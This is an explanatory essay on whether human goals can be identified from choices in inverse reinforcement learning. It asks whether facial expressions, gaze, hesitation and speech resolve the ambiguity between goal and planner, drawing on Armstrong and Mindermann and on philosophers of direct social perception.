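# Whether faces, gaze, hesitation and speech make human goals identifiable when choices do not

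## Why choices alone do not fix a person's goals

Goals are harder to observe than actions, so several fields try to infer goals from actions. Economists estimate what consumers want from what they buy. Computer scientists do something similar when they want a machine to carry out a task, such as clearing a table, whose aim nobody has managed to write down as a formula. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both traditions and find that in each, more than one set of wants can explain the same behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace this problem to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the cost function it minimises, which is generally not possible.

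One proposed remedy is to observe people's reactions as well as their choices, because frowning, hesitating, looking around, sighing and complaining seem to reveal what they want. Researchers disagree about how much these reactions add. Some think they are only more behaviour and need as much interpretation as choices do. Some philosophers hold that an observer can see what another person intends directly in their face or movements. Others treat expressions as good evidence, but only for someone who already has a model of how minds produce them.

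For example, Mara pauses at a canteen counter, glances at the salad and takes the soup. She grimaces at the first spoonful and says, "Fine." Without the pause, glance, grimace and remark, we would know only that she chose soup when salad was available, and at least four explanations fit that choice.

- Mara prefers soup to salad.
- She takes soup from habit, and would enjoy the salad more.
- She misjudges the soup. She takes it for a kind she likes, and it is a kind she likes less than salad.
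- She would rather eat salad, but wants to please the companion beside her, who recommended the soup.

### Goals, planners and policies

Here, a goal is what a person wants. Formal work represents it by a reward function R, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, or "state". For example, R might assign 1 to choosing soup at a particular counter and 0 to choosing salad. A policy π is the rule for what the person does in every state, including states nobody has observed. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour.

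Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that inferring goals from behaviour requires a premise about how behaviour depends on reward, which they call a behavioural model. The usual premise is that people choose well, with some random error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β·E[U(c)]). Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and gets closer to always picking the best option as β grows. If soup is worth 1 to Mara, salad is worth 0, and β is 2, she chooses soup over salad about 88 per cent of the time.

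Real people err in less regular ways, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, do not assume a particular pattern of error. They call the process that turns a person's goal into a policy, whether rational or not, a planner. A planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). It includes the person's good sense as well as their habits, false beliefs and weakness of will. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

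Each of the four explanations for Mara's choice pairs a planner with a reward function. If she prefers soup or wants to please her companion, her planner is competent and only the reward function differs, since it rewards either the taste or the companion's approval. If she acts from habit or misjudges the soup, her reward function ranks salad above this soup, but her planner fails to choose salad. Habit is the extreme case because its planner returns "soup" for any reward function R.

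A goal is non-identifiable when two or more different goals fit all possible observations of a given kind equally well. Someone who has watched Mara eat one lunch has too little data, and watching more lunches may fix that. But if her goal is non-identifiable from her lunches, even observing every lunch she could possibly eat would not determine it.

Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on what the observer wants the goal for. Skalse and Abate point out that a method that only has to imitate someone can use the wrong reward function, as long as it reproduces the person's behaviour. An app can repeat Mara's usual order without any model of why she orders it. The wrong reward function becomes a problem when the menu changes, or when the app is supposed to choose what is good for her. Rawat and Rust illustrate this by using the logarithm of each choice's observed probability as the reward.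 This reward reproduces anyone's observed behaviour perfectly, but it generally differs from the true one and can predict the wrong behaviour when the consequences of actions change.

### Three ambiguities

Some reward functions differ only in the scale they use. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) give the example of four states worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 under one reward function and 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 under another. An agent that always picks the best option behaves identically under both in every environment, because adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, changes no decision. They call this representational unidentifiability and regard it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They also discuss an agent that values everything equally. Such an agent may do anything, so no behaviour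 can rule out that an agent is indifferent.

Some reward functions lead to the same choices in the current environment but would lead to different choices in others. Amin and Singh describe an agent in a small maze that always walks to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y, which lies on a shortest path to x, is mildly rewarding too. The agent takes the same walk either way. If the walls are moved, the agent may settle for y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, which would show that y has value and roughly how much. Mara's wish to please her companion is another example, if we assume she chooses competently. When she eats alone, she will choose the soup again if she wanted it for its taste, but the salad if she chose the soup for approval.

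Suppose Mara chooses among three dishes on two kinds of day, cold and warm. Her reward function then consists of six numbers, one for each dish on each kind of day. Her choice frequencies supply only four independent numbers, because the three frequencies on each kind of day must add up to one. That leaves two numbers free, one for each kind of day, or state. Cao and colleagues prove that one number per state stays free in general for a standard model of noisy choice. Her choices therefore don't determine how much of an action's appeal lies in the action itself and how much in what follows from it. For example, Mara may choose soup because she likes it or because she likes the quiet table next to the soup counter.

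Choices observed in several environments can determine goals that choices in one environment leave open. Amin and Singh describe a procedure for an experimenter who can design environments freely. The experimenter first finds the agent's best and worst states by offering choices between pairs. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds, halving the range each time, until the agent is close to indifferent. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. In their simulated ten-by-ten mazes, where the best square was worth 10, the best method using a single environment still missed the value of some square by more than 5. Cao and colleagues similarly show that, when an agent's choices are noisy, two environments with sufficiently different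 dynamics, or two different rates of discounting the future, determine the reward up to an added constant. The scale of the reward is also determined in this case, because a known amount of noise provides a unit of measurement.

Both results depend on an assumption about how the agent plans. Amin and Singh assume that it acts optimally in each environment, and Cao and colleagues assume that it errs in a known, regular way. Without such an assumption, a further ambiguity arises.

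*Goal and planner.* When the observer does not know how well a person pursues a goal, the same choices can fit different goals paired with different planners. In the formula for noisy choice, for example, doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In stronger cases, assuming a different planner reverses the inferred preference. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled a person choosing where to eat, and allowed for false beliefs and for temptation, meaning a pull towards whatever is close at hand. On three outings the simulated person ended up twice at a doughnut shop and once at a vegetarian café. A method that assumes no temptation concludes that this person prefers doughnuts, and treats the café visit as noise. From the same three outings, the model with temptation gave a probability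 of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Evans and colleagues also mention a smoker who smokes every day and wishes to quit. A method might predict the smoker's actions very well and still get their values wrong.

People with different goals can also make the same choice because their beliefs differ. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand against Bob, who is betting as if his were stronger still. She calls. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. The two goals are opposites in that hand, yet both lead her to call. The natural way to find out which goal she has is to watch her in other situations, for instance when she knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that this works in practice with a human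 Alice, but add that people who read one another this way already rely on many assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour.

More observation often helps, but it may not be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows a person's complete policy, so no future action would be a surprise. They prove that even then, for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly that policy. In the canteen, a hundred more lunches might show Mara giving up the soup once she knows what is in it. That would suggest she had held a mistaken belief, if we assume that she acts on her beliefs and corrects them when she can. But this is an assumption about her planner. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions like this, which let us choose between explanations that no observation can separate.

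The dispute over faces, gaze and speech concerns this last ambiguity, between goal and planner. Differences of scale are harmless. Observing more choices in more settings can resolve differences that another environment would expose. Expressive signals could at most make that easier, which may be valuable, since nobody can rearrange Mara's world at will. But the ambiguity between goal and planner remains even after all possible choices have been observed, so to resolve it, expressive signals would have to provide information that choices cannot.

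### What expressive signals are

An expressive signal is an observable reaction other than the choice, such as a facial movement, glance, pause, tone of voice or spoken reaction. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) describe an existing division of human feedback into explicit and implicit, which they find rather broad. People give explicit feedback deliberately, and a learning system can use it as it stands. Implicit feedback, such as facial expressions and remarks not directed at the system, needs processing first. The division also leaves out when the reaction occurs, which matters a good deal for questions about goals.

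Mara pauses and glances at the salad while she is choosing. She has not tasted anything yet, so these reactions can depend on what she expects and how hard she finds the decision, but not on how the soup turns out. She grimaces after tasting the soup, and the grimace may reflect the gap between what she got and what she wanted or expected. It therefore bears much more directly than the pause or the glance on whether she misjudged the soup.

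Speech can come at either point. Here it counts only as a reaction, such as the flatness of Mara's "fine", a delay before it, an exclamation, or a muttered "I should have had the salad". When Mara ranks the dishes for a survey, she gives a considered report, which has its own problems, whereas she blurts out regret because of what has just happened. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a regretful sentence also states something. The blog post *Normative assumptions* considers the premise that stated regret is accurate and suggests extending it to other things people say.

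These reactions are evidence about a goal only if we make a linking assumption, a premise about how a signal depends on the goal. For example, we might assume that people grimace when they get something they do not want. Mara's grimace then makes it less likely that she simply prefers this soup. The other three explanations remain plausible, because in each of them she ends up with soup she would rather not be eating. If the soup merely burnt her tongue, however, the grimace is not evidence about her tastes. Her "fine" might be a courtesy to the companion, which would favour the wish to please, but only with a further premise about when people are polite.

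Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 online workers as they read chatbot answers. In part of the study, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. Systems that had only the text predicted the preference correctly about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised the figure to 64 per cent. But Chang and colleagues chose what to measure on the assumption that people spend longer reading an answer they like, and they trained their predictor on the workers' stated preferences, so the link between the signals and preference came from those statements. They also suggest that the mouse data helped partly because long answers forced readers to scroll, which means a signal can depend on the situation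 as well as on what the person wants.

The expression rule, e, is the process that turns a person's goal and situation into expressive signals. It plays the same role for faces and voices as the planner does for choices, and the observer sees neither directly. Let x be the complete record of Mara's expressive signals in every situation. The goals that fit her choices are all the R for which p(R) = π for some planner the observer is willing to consider. The goals that fit both her choices and her expressions must also satisfy e(R) = x for some expression rule the observer is willing to consider, and a linking assumption restricts which rules those are. The second set of goals can never be larger than the first. The disputed question is whether it is smaller and, if so, whether the signals shrank it or the observer did by deciding beforehand what a grimace may mean.

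## The view that expression is only more behaviour

The most sceptical view is that Mara's grimace is just more behaviour, and that it rules out none of her possible goals without an assumption that links expressions to goals. The argument for this view starts from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about choices.

### Why simplicity does not single out the true goal

Armstrong and Mindermann prove in Theorem 1 that, for any reward function and any policy π, some planner maps that reward function to π. Their one-line proof uses the planner p that returns π for every reward function. This is the habit explanation of Mara's lunch, extended to everything she does, and it fits equally well whether she loves soup or loathes it.

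This is a problem for anyone who wants to help Mara. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a helper's failure by its regret, meaning how much less reward the helper's policy earns than the best policy would. Applying a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its regret at least half as large as the worst possible. The helper cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function remains compatible with Mara's behaviour.

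An obvious reply is that we can rule out contrived planners, such as one that ignores every goal, by preferring simple explanations, as scientists do. Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper deals with this reply. They measure the complexity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They then construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit the policy perfectly without explaining it.

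- (p_π, 0). The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π regardless. Mara wants nothing and behaves as she does anyway.
- (p_g, R_π). The reward function R_π gives 1 to whatever Mara does in each state and 0 to everything else. The "greedy" planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Mara is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to do exactly what she does.
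- (−p_g, −R_π). The reward function gives −1 to whatever Mara does, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward. Mara always does what she least wants.

The degenerate pairs are almost as simple as any explanation of her behaviour can be. A short addition that applies p to R turns a program for the correct pair into a program for π. Another short addition, such as "assign 1 to whatever π does", turns that into a program for a degenerate pair. The correct pair therefore cannot be simpler than the degenerate ones by more than the length of these additions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only programming languages in which the additions are short, though one could design a language that gives the correct pair a one-character name.

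They also try other measures of simplicity. Penalising slow programs doesn't help, because the indifferent planner p_π doesn't use the reward function and runs about as fast as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex removes all three pairs, but allows hybrids, such as a Mara who is indifferent in half of all situations and greedy in the other half.

A fourth rival, the sign flip, reverses both parts of the correct pair. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If (p, R) fits everything Mara does, so does (−p, −R), in which she wants the opposite of what R rewards but acts as p would if she wanted what R rewards. The flip adds only two minus signs to the program, so a preference for simple explanations can favour one account only slightly,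 and may favour the wrong one. If Mara wanted salad but reliably chose soup, for example, the flipped account would be that she wanted soup and chose it competently, which is a simpler explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann go on to argue that the pair most people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They call their arguments "mostly qualitative" and state the conclusion as a conjecture. Their main argument is that a reasonable pair has to specify how biased a person is in every situation. For example, people offer more for a product after seeing a high but irrelevant number, and this bias seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to include that difference, whereas the two degenerate pairs with an indifferent or greedy planner contain no bias. The blog post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* makes the same point,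 that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than their full policy does.

The argument has a gap, because a pair can contain more information than the policy and still be the shortest way to generate it. If human brains work by something like wanting and planning, the shortest program that reproduces human behaviour may well contain both. When Armstrong and Mindermann submitted the paper to NeurIPS in 2018, one reviewer expected the claim to hold but asked for more rigorous support, and raised the score after reading their reply. The sign flip doesn't depend on the conjecture, because the opposite pair differs in length from the correct one by only a few symbols, however complex the correct one is.

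Physics also has rival explanations that no observation can separate, but nobody worries about them. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, another blog post, describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. An engineer could use this theory without ever getting a wrong result. But a helper who has Mara's goal backwards will bring her the wrong dish, even while predicting her lunches perfectly.

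### Extending the argument to faces

Armstrong and Mindermann do not treat expression separately. The extension that follows is new here, although it uses only their methods.

The quickest way to include Mara's facial expressions is to count them as part of her actions. An action is then a choice plus an expression, such as (soup, grimace), and a policy assigns one of these pairs to every state. Theorem 1 holds for any set of actions, so for every reward function, some planner still produces all of Mara's choices and expressions.

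This version treats Mara's grimace as a choice, and one may object that facial expressions aren't chosen. We can instead give expression its own rule e, with e(R) = x, where x is the record of all her expressive signals. If we define −e in the same way as −p, so that −e(R) = e(−R), then −p(−R) = π and −e(−R) = x. The triples (p, e, R) and (−p, −e, −R) therefore predict the same choices and the same faces everywhere. In the second triple, Mara has the opposite goal, pursues it in the opposite way and shows the opposite reaction to getting it.

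A stronger result is just as easy to prove. Let G be the set of goals that fit Mara's choices, given the planners the observer will consider, and let G′ be the set of goals that fit both her choices and her faces. If the observer puts no restriction on e, then G′ = G.

Every goal in G′ is in G by definition. For the other direction, take any R in G and again let e be the constant rule that returns x for every goal. Then e(R) = x, so R is in G′.

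The result holds for any set of planners, even a set of one. An observer who knows exactly how Mara makes decisions, and has used this to rule out most goals, learns nothing more from her face unless the observer can also rule out some expression rules.

An observer might reject the constant rule as another cheat, since it makes Mara's face unresponsive to what she wants. Requiring different goals to produce different faces excludes that rule but still doesn't identify her goal. Take any rule that meets this requirement, and let y be the record it returns for some goal R in G. Exchanging x and y throughout the rule gives a new rule that still assigns different faces to different goals, but returns x for R. The observer therefore has to know which face goes with which goal, not just that faces are informative.

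This view depends on letting the observer combine any planner with any expression rule. Someone might object that Mara's distaste, which makes her grimace, must also make her less likely to choose soup next time. That would narrow the set of possible goals, but it is a linking assumption, because it ties her expressions to her choices.

Suppose, as a small example of the result, that Mara takes soup and grimaces. She prefers either soup or salad. Her planner is competent (it picks the dish she prefers), contrary (it picks the other one) or habitual (it picks soup regardless). Her expression rule is sincere (she smiles at the dish she prefers and grimaces at the other), reversed (she grimaces at the dish she prefers and smiles at the other) or fixed (she grimaces at all food).

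| Mara's goal | Planners that lead to soup | Expression rules that lead to a grimace |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers soup | competent, habitual | reversed, fixed |
| Prefers salad | contrary, habitual | sincere, fixed |

Before Mara tastes the soup, each goal has two possible planners and three possible expression rules, which makes six combinations. The grimace cuts this to four for each goal, ruling out a third of the explanations but neither goal. If we set aside the habitual planner and the fixed grimace, two explanations are left: either she chose well and grimaces at things she likes, or she chose badly and her face is sincere. Each is the sign flip of the other. We have learnt that her choice and her face point to different dishes, so one of them must be misleading, but we don't know which.

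Published work on other kinds of signal has reached similar results. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a finding that when the channel from a hidden reward to the observed signals is unconstrained, any fixed method can do very badly in at least one of the worlds that look the same. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) considers several experts who compare outcomes and who may be reliable, uninformative or systematically reversed. Each expert has a trust value α, and the probability that they favour one outcome over another depends only on α multiplied by the difference in reward. Multiplying every α and every reward by minus one leaves these products unchanged, so the judgements alone can't distinguish reliable experts and one ranking of outcomes from reversed experts and the opposite ranking. Knowing that one expert is reliable fixes the sign for the others who judged the same outcomes,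 but that knowledge has to come from outside the data.

### What a fixed expression rule buys

If the observer knows the expression rule but nothing about the planner, the choices exclude no goal, by Theorem 1, but the faces exclude every goal for which e(R) differs from x. In the table, fixing the sincere rule leaves only one goal, a preference for salad, though we still don't know whether Mara took the soup out of habit or perversity. If we are more confident about people's faces than about their competence, this is a gain that a sceptic can accept.

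In the framework of *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), an observation counts as feedback only if it translates into a set of reward functions that it permits. Several pieces of feedback together permit only the reward functions in all of their sets. A grimace excludes some reward functions if the rule linking it to them is known, but if that rule is unrestricted, the grimace permits every reward function and adding it changes nothing.

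Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, turn the idea that every signal is behaviour into a method. Researchers have inferred rewards from demonstrations, from comparisons, and even from a person pushing a robot away or switching it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan propose to treat all of these as choices that the person makes in light of the reward, often without meaning to communicate anything. On this approach, Mara's grimace would be a choice of that face over a smile or a blank look. The observer would still have to specify which faces were available to her and what each would have stood for, which amounts to writing down an expression rule.

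Armstrong gives an example involving speech in the first of the *Normative assumptions* posts, which is about regret in the everyday sense. A person receives either a sword or an iPhone, each with a 50 per cent chance, and then says whether they are happy with the gift. This person says they are happy with the sword and unhappy with the iPhone. The model has one number, α, for how much more they value the sword than the iPhone, and other numbers for how much they value saying "happy" or "unhappy" in each case. Armstrong allows only two planners, one fully rational and one fully anti-rational, which always does the worst thing according to its own values.

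The person has no control over the gift, so their behaviour constrains only the value they attach to the words, not α. A rational person must want to say "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone, and an anti-rational person must want the reverse, but either could prefer either gift.

If we also assume that expressed regret is accurate, this person must want the sword at least as much as the iPhone, so α is at least zero. This settles the person's goal regarding the gifts but not their planner, because an anti-rational person who wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and botches the lie would still fit.

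Armstrong separates the two planners by letting the person act to raise or lower the chance of getting the sword. Trying to get it and then expressing satisfaction fits the rational planner, while avoiding it and then expressing satisfaction fits the anti-rational one. But having two kinds of decision also allows mixed planners, such as one that is rational about obtaining gifts and anti-rational about discussing them. These take longer to describe, so simplicity, which could not separate a goal from its opposite, now counts against them. If the person's efforts match their statements over many variants of the experiment, and we assume that the statements are accurate, the simplest explanation is that the person is rational.

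Armstrong himself is lukewarm about the premise. People don't express regret accurately when a beloved but formal relative has just handed them the present, and sometimes they are talking about something else. A realistic premise would have to specify when it applies, with exceptions for cases like Mara's polite "fine". A long list of exceptions would make the premise complex, which undermines the appeal to simplicity.

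Even "yes" and "no" depend on an expression rule. In the slides for *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, W. Bradley Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, presents "a model of human head motion", in which a person who is offered a service moves their head one way if they want it and another way if they don't. In his examples, the person signals no to an oil change for their car and yes to a swimming trip for their child. Knox adds that the two movements swap meanings in Bulgaria. An assistant that applied the wrong model there would order the unwanted oil change and decline the swimming trip.

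The two models are an expression rule and its reversal, and head movements alone fit both. A visitor to Bulgaria soon learns that shaking the head means yes, by noticing that people who shake their heads at an offer of coffee then drink it. This inference is sound if people generally drink what they want and leave what they don't, which is an assumption about their planner. A sceptic about goals can't use choices to interpret faces and then use faces to interpret choices without taking one of them on trust.

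Correcting a wrong expression rule can be harder than this. *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable* imagines an alien who concludes that humans are sincere when they speak in public under strong emotion, and insincere when they speak calmly in private. The alien's evidence is that people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, and the praise better fits their obedient behaviour. If we calmly explain the mistake in private, the alien discounts the explanation because it is calm and private. If we stage an emotional public appeal instead, it seems contrived, and the alien adds a clause to its rule to cover contrived appeals. The story describes speech, but an observer who believed that people hide their true reactions behind grimaces could explain away objections in the same way.

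Knox has since helped to try the opposite approach, changing people to fit the rule. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) studies whether one can influence people to express their preferences in the way a learning method assumes. That may work for raters who compare pairs of outcomes on a screen, but it is hard to see how anyone would do the same for grimaces.

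### Output or trace

In the argument so far, a face is an output, like a choice. But a face might also expose a step on the way to the choice, which could matter a great deal because the theorem is about what people do, not how they come to do it.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann return to Alice, the poker player who calls Bob's bet either to win his money or to flatter him by losing. They give two short programs she might be running. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates her chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who could read them would say that the first Alice wants money and the second wants to flatter Bob. Inspecting how Alice decides might therefore reveal a goal that can't be identified from her choice alone.

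They caution that this reading depends on trusting that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really is one, and nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* gives an example in which part of Alice's program computes a number from how confident Bob looks. The number measures her risk of losing if she takes confidence as a sign of strong cards, but her chance of winning if she thinks Bob is a skilled bluffer, so the goal we attribute to her reverses. The post suggests that it would be more reasonable to treat the number as an estimate of how good Bob's hand was if, for example, Alice revised it in the right direction each time he showed his cards.

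Whether expressions give this kind of access is disputed. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists three ways to learn about the models people use in their heads: access to the model itself, regret and surprise, and statements that we decide to treat as truthful. Only the first can separate two people whose outputs are identical. The post treats regret and surprise as outputs, because once we have defined which behaviours count as regret, two people with the same outputs will show the same regret. *Learning human preferences* says that humans have some access to one another's inner workings, as when we see someone freeze on a stage and know that they are afraid. But it attributes this to a theory of mind that we already have. Somebody has to add the premise that a red face and shouting mean anger, because observation alone does not supply it.

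Suppose Alice's eyes widen as she calls. If they widen whenever she thinks she holds the winning hand, we can tell that she wants money, since only the Alice who wants money expects to win. But they might instead widen whenever she expects to get what she wants, which both Alices do. Her eyes reflect a step in her reasoning either way, and we can't learn her goal from them without knowing which step. She may also be controlling her face. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* points out that people have strong reasons to mislead others about both their poker strategy and their romantic interests, so asking Alice directly might not help either.

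*Figuring out what Alice wants*, a later post by Armstrong, argues that looking inside the process avoids the theorem, because two people with the same policy can then have different preferences. A commenter replies that one still has to assume which parts of the brain are the person's own models and which of their markings mean "good". Both are right. Two people who make identical choices may have different inner processes, and if their faces differ as a result, the faces carry information that the choices lack. But the complete record x already includes those faces, so the result for unrestricted expression rules covers them, however they arise. Calling a grimace a trace of an inner process restricts e, because it specifies what causes the grimace.

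Some expressions are better candidates for this than others, and Mara's "fine" is among the worst. Response times may be among the best, because weighing two dishes takes time whether or not she wants anyone to know she is doing it. Evidence about what causes a given expression could come from anatomy, from experiments in which the researcher already knows what people want, or from the assumption that Mara is built much as we are, but none of it is in the record of her own choices and faces.

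## The view that intentions are visible in expression

Philosophers who defend direct perception hold that we sometimes see another person's anger, pain or intention in what that person does, much as we see a cup on a desk, so we need no rule to infer the mental state from the movement. They therefore reject the sceptic's approach of starting with a record of Mara's movements and asking which hidden goal lies behind them. Max Scheler, a German phenomenologist (a philosopher who studies how things appear in experience), gave the classic statement of direct perception when he wrote that we are directly acquainted with another person's joy in their laughter and with their shame in their blushing.

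In *Direct Social Perception*, Krueger (2018) uses the term "unobservability principle" for the assumption that these philosophers oppose. According to this principle, mental states are inside the skull, so only their owner has access to them and everyone else must learn about them indirectly. Krueger quotes psychologists who state the principle outright, including one who describes other people's mental states as "completely hidden from the senses".

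Spaulding criticises the view in *On Whether We Can See Intentions*, but first sets it out by identifying two assumptions that the philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Daniel Hutto reject. These are that we begin by perceiving mere movement, and that we then give it meaning, either by theorising about its psychological causes or by drawing an analogy with ourselves. Gallagher and Hutto reply that behaviour is meaningful to us from the start, and that when someone lifts a glass of water to their lips, we see the intention to drink.

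Suppose Mara tastes her soup, and her brows lower and her upper lip rises. Her companion at the table would probably say that she didn't like the soup, rather than describe her brows and lip. Defenders of direct perception hold that people actually see her dislike, and that a description of her brows and lip is an abstraction from what they see. They disagree about what makes it possible to see the dislike.

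### Skilled perception

When Gallagher wrote *Direct perception in the intersubjective context* (2008), two theories dominated research on how we understand other people. "Theory theory" holds that we apply a theory of how minds work, and "simulation theory" holds that we recreate the other person's state in ourselves. Gallagher objects that proponents of both add a further process to perception because they underestimate how much perception can do alone.

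*Why Direct Social Perception Theory Needs To Be More Gibsonian* (Meyer and Baggs, 2025) discusses Gallagher's example of looking at his own car. If perception were "dumb", he would see redness and a shape and then have to work out that this was his car, whereas with "smart" perception he sees the car as a whole. Gallagher argues that in ordinary social situations, perception is smart enough for us to see what someone is doing and feeling, with little need for theory or simulation.

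He sometimes puts the point differently. In a 2007 passage quoted in Van Grunsven's *Enactivism and the Paradox of Moral Perception* (2021), he writes that we usually try to get into the other person's world, which we already share, and not into their mind. We understand their gestures in context without looking beyond them to mental states. On this account, once we understand the action in its setting, there is no separate intention left to find.

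Suppose a friend standing beside Mara hears her companion recommend the soup, watches Mara pause and glance at the salad, and sees that she takes the soup out of politeness. A stranger who joins the queue a moment later sees only someone getting lunch. Gallagher's version allows for this difference because it treats perception as a skill that depends on the situation and on the perceiver's history.

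Krueger and Overgaard (2012), in *Seeing Subjectivity*, cite work by Runeson and Frykholm in which viewers saw only patches of light on the body of a person lifting a box. The viewers could judge how heavy the box was and how heavy the lifter had expected it to be. When the lifter pretended that the box was heavy, the viewers could tell both its real weight and the weight the lifter wanted to convey. So expectations and intentions shape movement in ways that other people can pick up. But the experiment doesn't show how people pick them up, since a fast unconscious inference would produce the same judgments.

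Skill in perceiving others also has limits. Van Grunsven observes that we do it almost effortlessly and also fail at it all the time. Her main example is the widespread failure to see some autistic people's behaviour as expressing a meaningful point of view. Gallagher later argued that we normally understand people by interacting with them rather than by observing them. Meyer and Baggs point out that this is hard to reconcile with the example of the car, which Gallagher knows by looking at it. If Gallagher's later view is right, Mara's companion, who can ask about the soup and watch her answer, is better placed to understand her than someone studying a film of the lunch.

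### Expression as part of the state

Krueger and Overgaard think defenders of direct perception have been vague about what "expression" means, and they distinguish three senses. In the first, a mental state causes behaviour and stays hidden behind it, so we have to infer the state. The second comes from the philosopher Joel Smith, who compares seeing a frown to seeing the front of a solid object. We experience the object as having a back we don't see, and we experience the person's misery as present in a similar way. Krueger and Overgaard reply that we can walk round the object and look at its back, whereas walking round a miserable person only shows us more behaviour.

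They adopt the third sense, in which expressive behaviour is a proper part of some mental states (a part but not the whole). An emotion, for example, may consist of brain processes, a feeling and a facial expression. Someone who sees the expression then sees part of the emotion itself.

The philosopher Pierre Jacob objects that this view is behaviourism, the doctrine that there is nothing more to a mental state than behaviour. Krueger and Overgaard reply that we can see a thing by seeing only part of it, as people who see the tip of an iceberg have seen an iceberg. William McNeill raises a harder objection, that one can see several trees in a wood without seeing the wood. Krueger, following Overgaard, replies that it depends on the part. A visitor who has seen the main buildings of the University of Exeter has seen the university, but a visitor who has seen only a pebble from its grounds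 has not. The view therefore works only if seeing a grimace, like seeing the main buildings, is enough to count as seeing the whole it belongs to.

The main evidence that expression is part of emotion comes from people who cannot make facial expressions. People with Moebius syndrome are born with facial paralysis, and some describe weakened emotions. One spoke of thinking happy or thinking sad without really feeling it. Another learnt to express emotions, and so to feel them, after copying gestures seen on holiday in Spain. Since people with a lifelong condition have nothing to compare their feelings with, Krueger adds cases of paralysis acquired later. A person with Bell's palsy described an "emotional limbo" that lifted over several months as movement returned to the face. People whose facial muscles have been weakened by Botox also report less intense emotions.

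These cases show that the face affects the feeling, but they show less clearly that the face is part of the feeling. We would expect the same results if signals from the facial muscles merely strengthened an emotion located in the brain. Ken Aizawa raises the opposite kind of case, in which surgical patients given a paralysing drug have been awake and in great pain but unable to move at all. Krueger replies that the inner parts of a state can continue without the outer part, as they do when we sleep. This reply is consistent, but it implies that the outer part is not always needed.

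If the view is right, it rules out the sign flip, in which Mara likes the soup and grimaces because she likes it. If a grimace is part of distaste, a different rule could not have made it an output of enjoyment, and a Mara who grimaced in this way would have part of the state of disliking the soup. Krueger and Overgaard do not discuss reward functions, but ruling out the sign flip would be their view's most useful contribution for someone trying to learn a goal.

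This version of the view offers less support for the claim that observers can recognize mental states, since it allows them to see a state without knowing which state it is. Krueger and Overgaard say that an observer who mistakes another person's disgust for sadness or an oncoming sneeze has still seen the disgust. Likewise, Mara's companion could see her distaste and take it for a burnt tongue.

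### The good case and the bad case

John McDowell's 1982 version concerns what an observer can know. He was responding to the idea that behaviour provides "criteria" for mental states, meaning conditions that entitle us to say, for instance, that someone is in pain. On the account he opposed, a person in pain and a skilled pretender both satisfy the criteria, but the pretence defeats them. *McDowell and scepticism about other minds* explains that if the observer experiences the same satisfied criteria either way, it is a matter of luck whether the pain is there, so the observer never knows that it is.

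McDowell argues instead that the pretender only appears to satisfy the criteria. When someone really satisfies them, the observer's experience reveals the pain itself. Philosophers now call this kind of position epistemological disjunctivism. The observer has either the fact or a mere appearance, and the two cases share no neutral evidence from which the observer must infer the rest. *Criteria for indefeasible knowledge* discusses the difficulty that genuine and illusory experiences seem indistinguishable.

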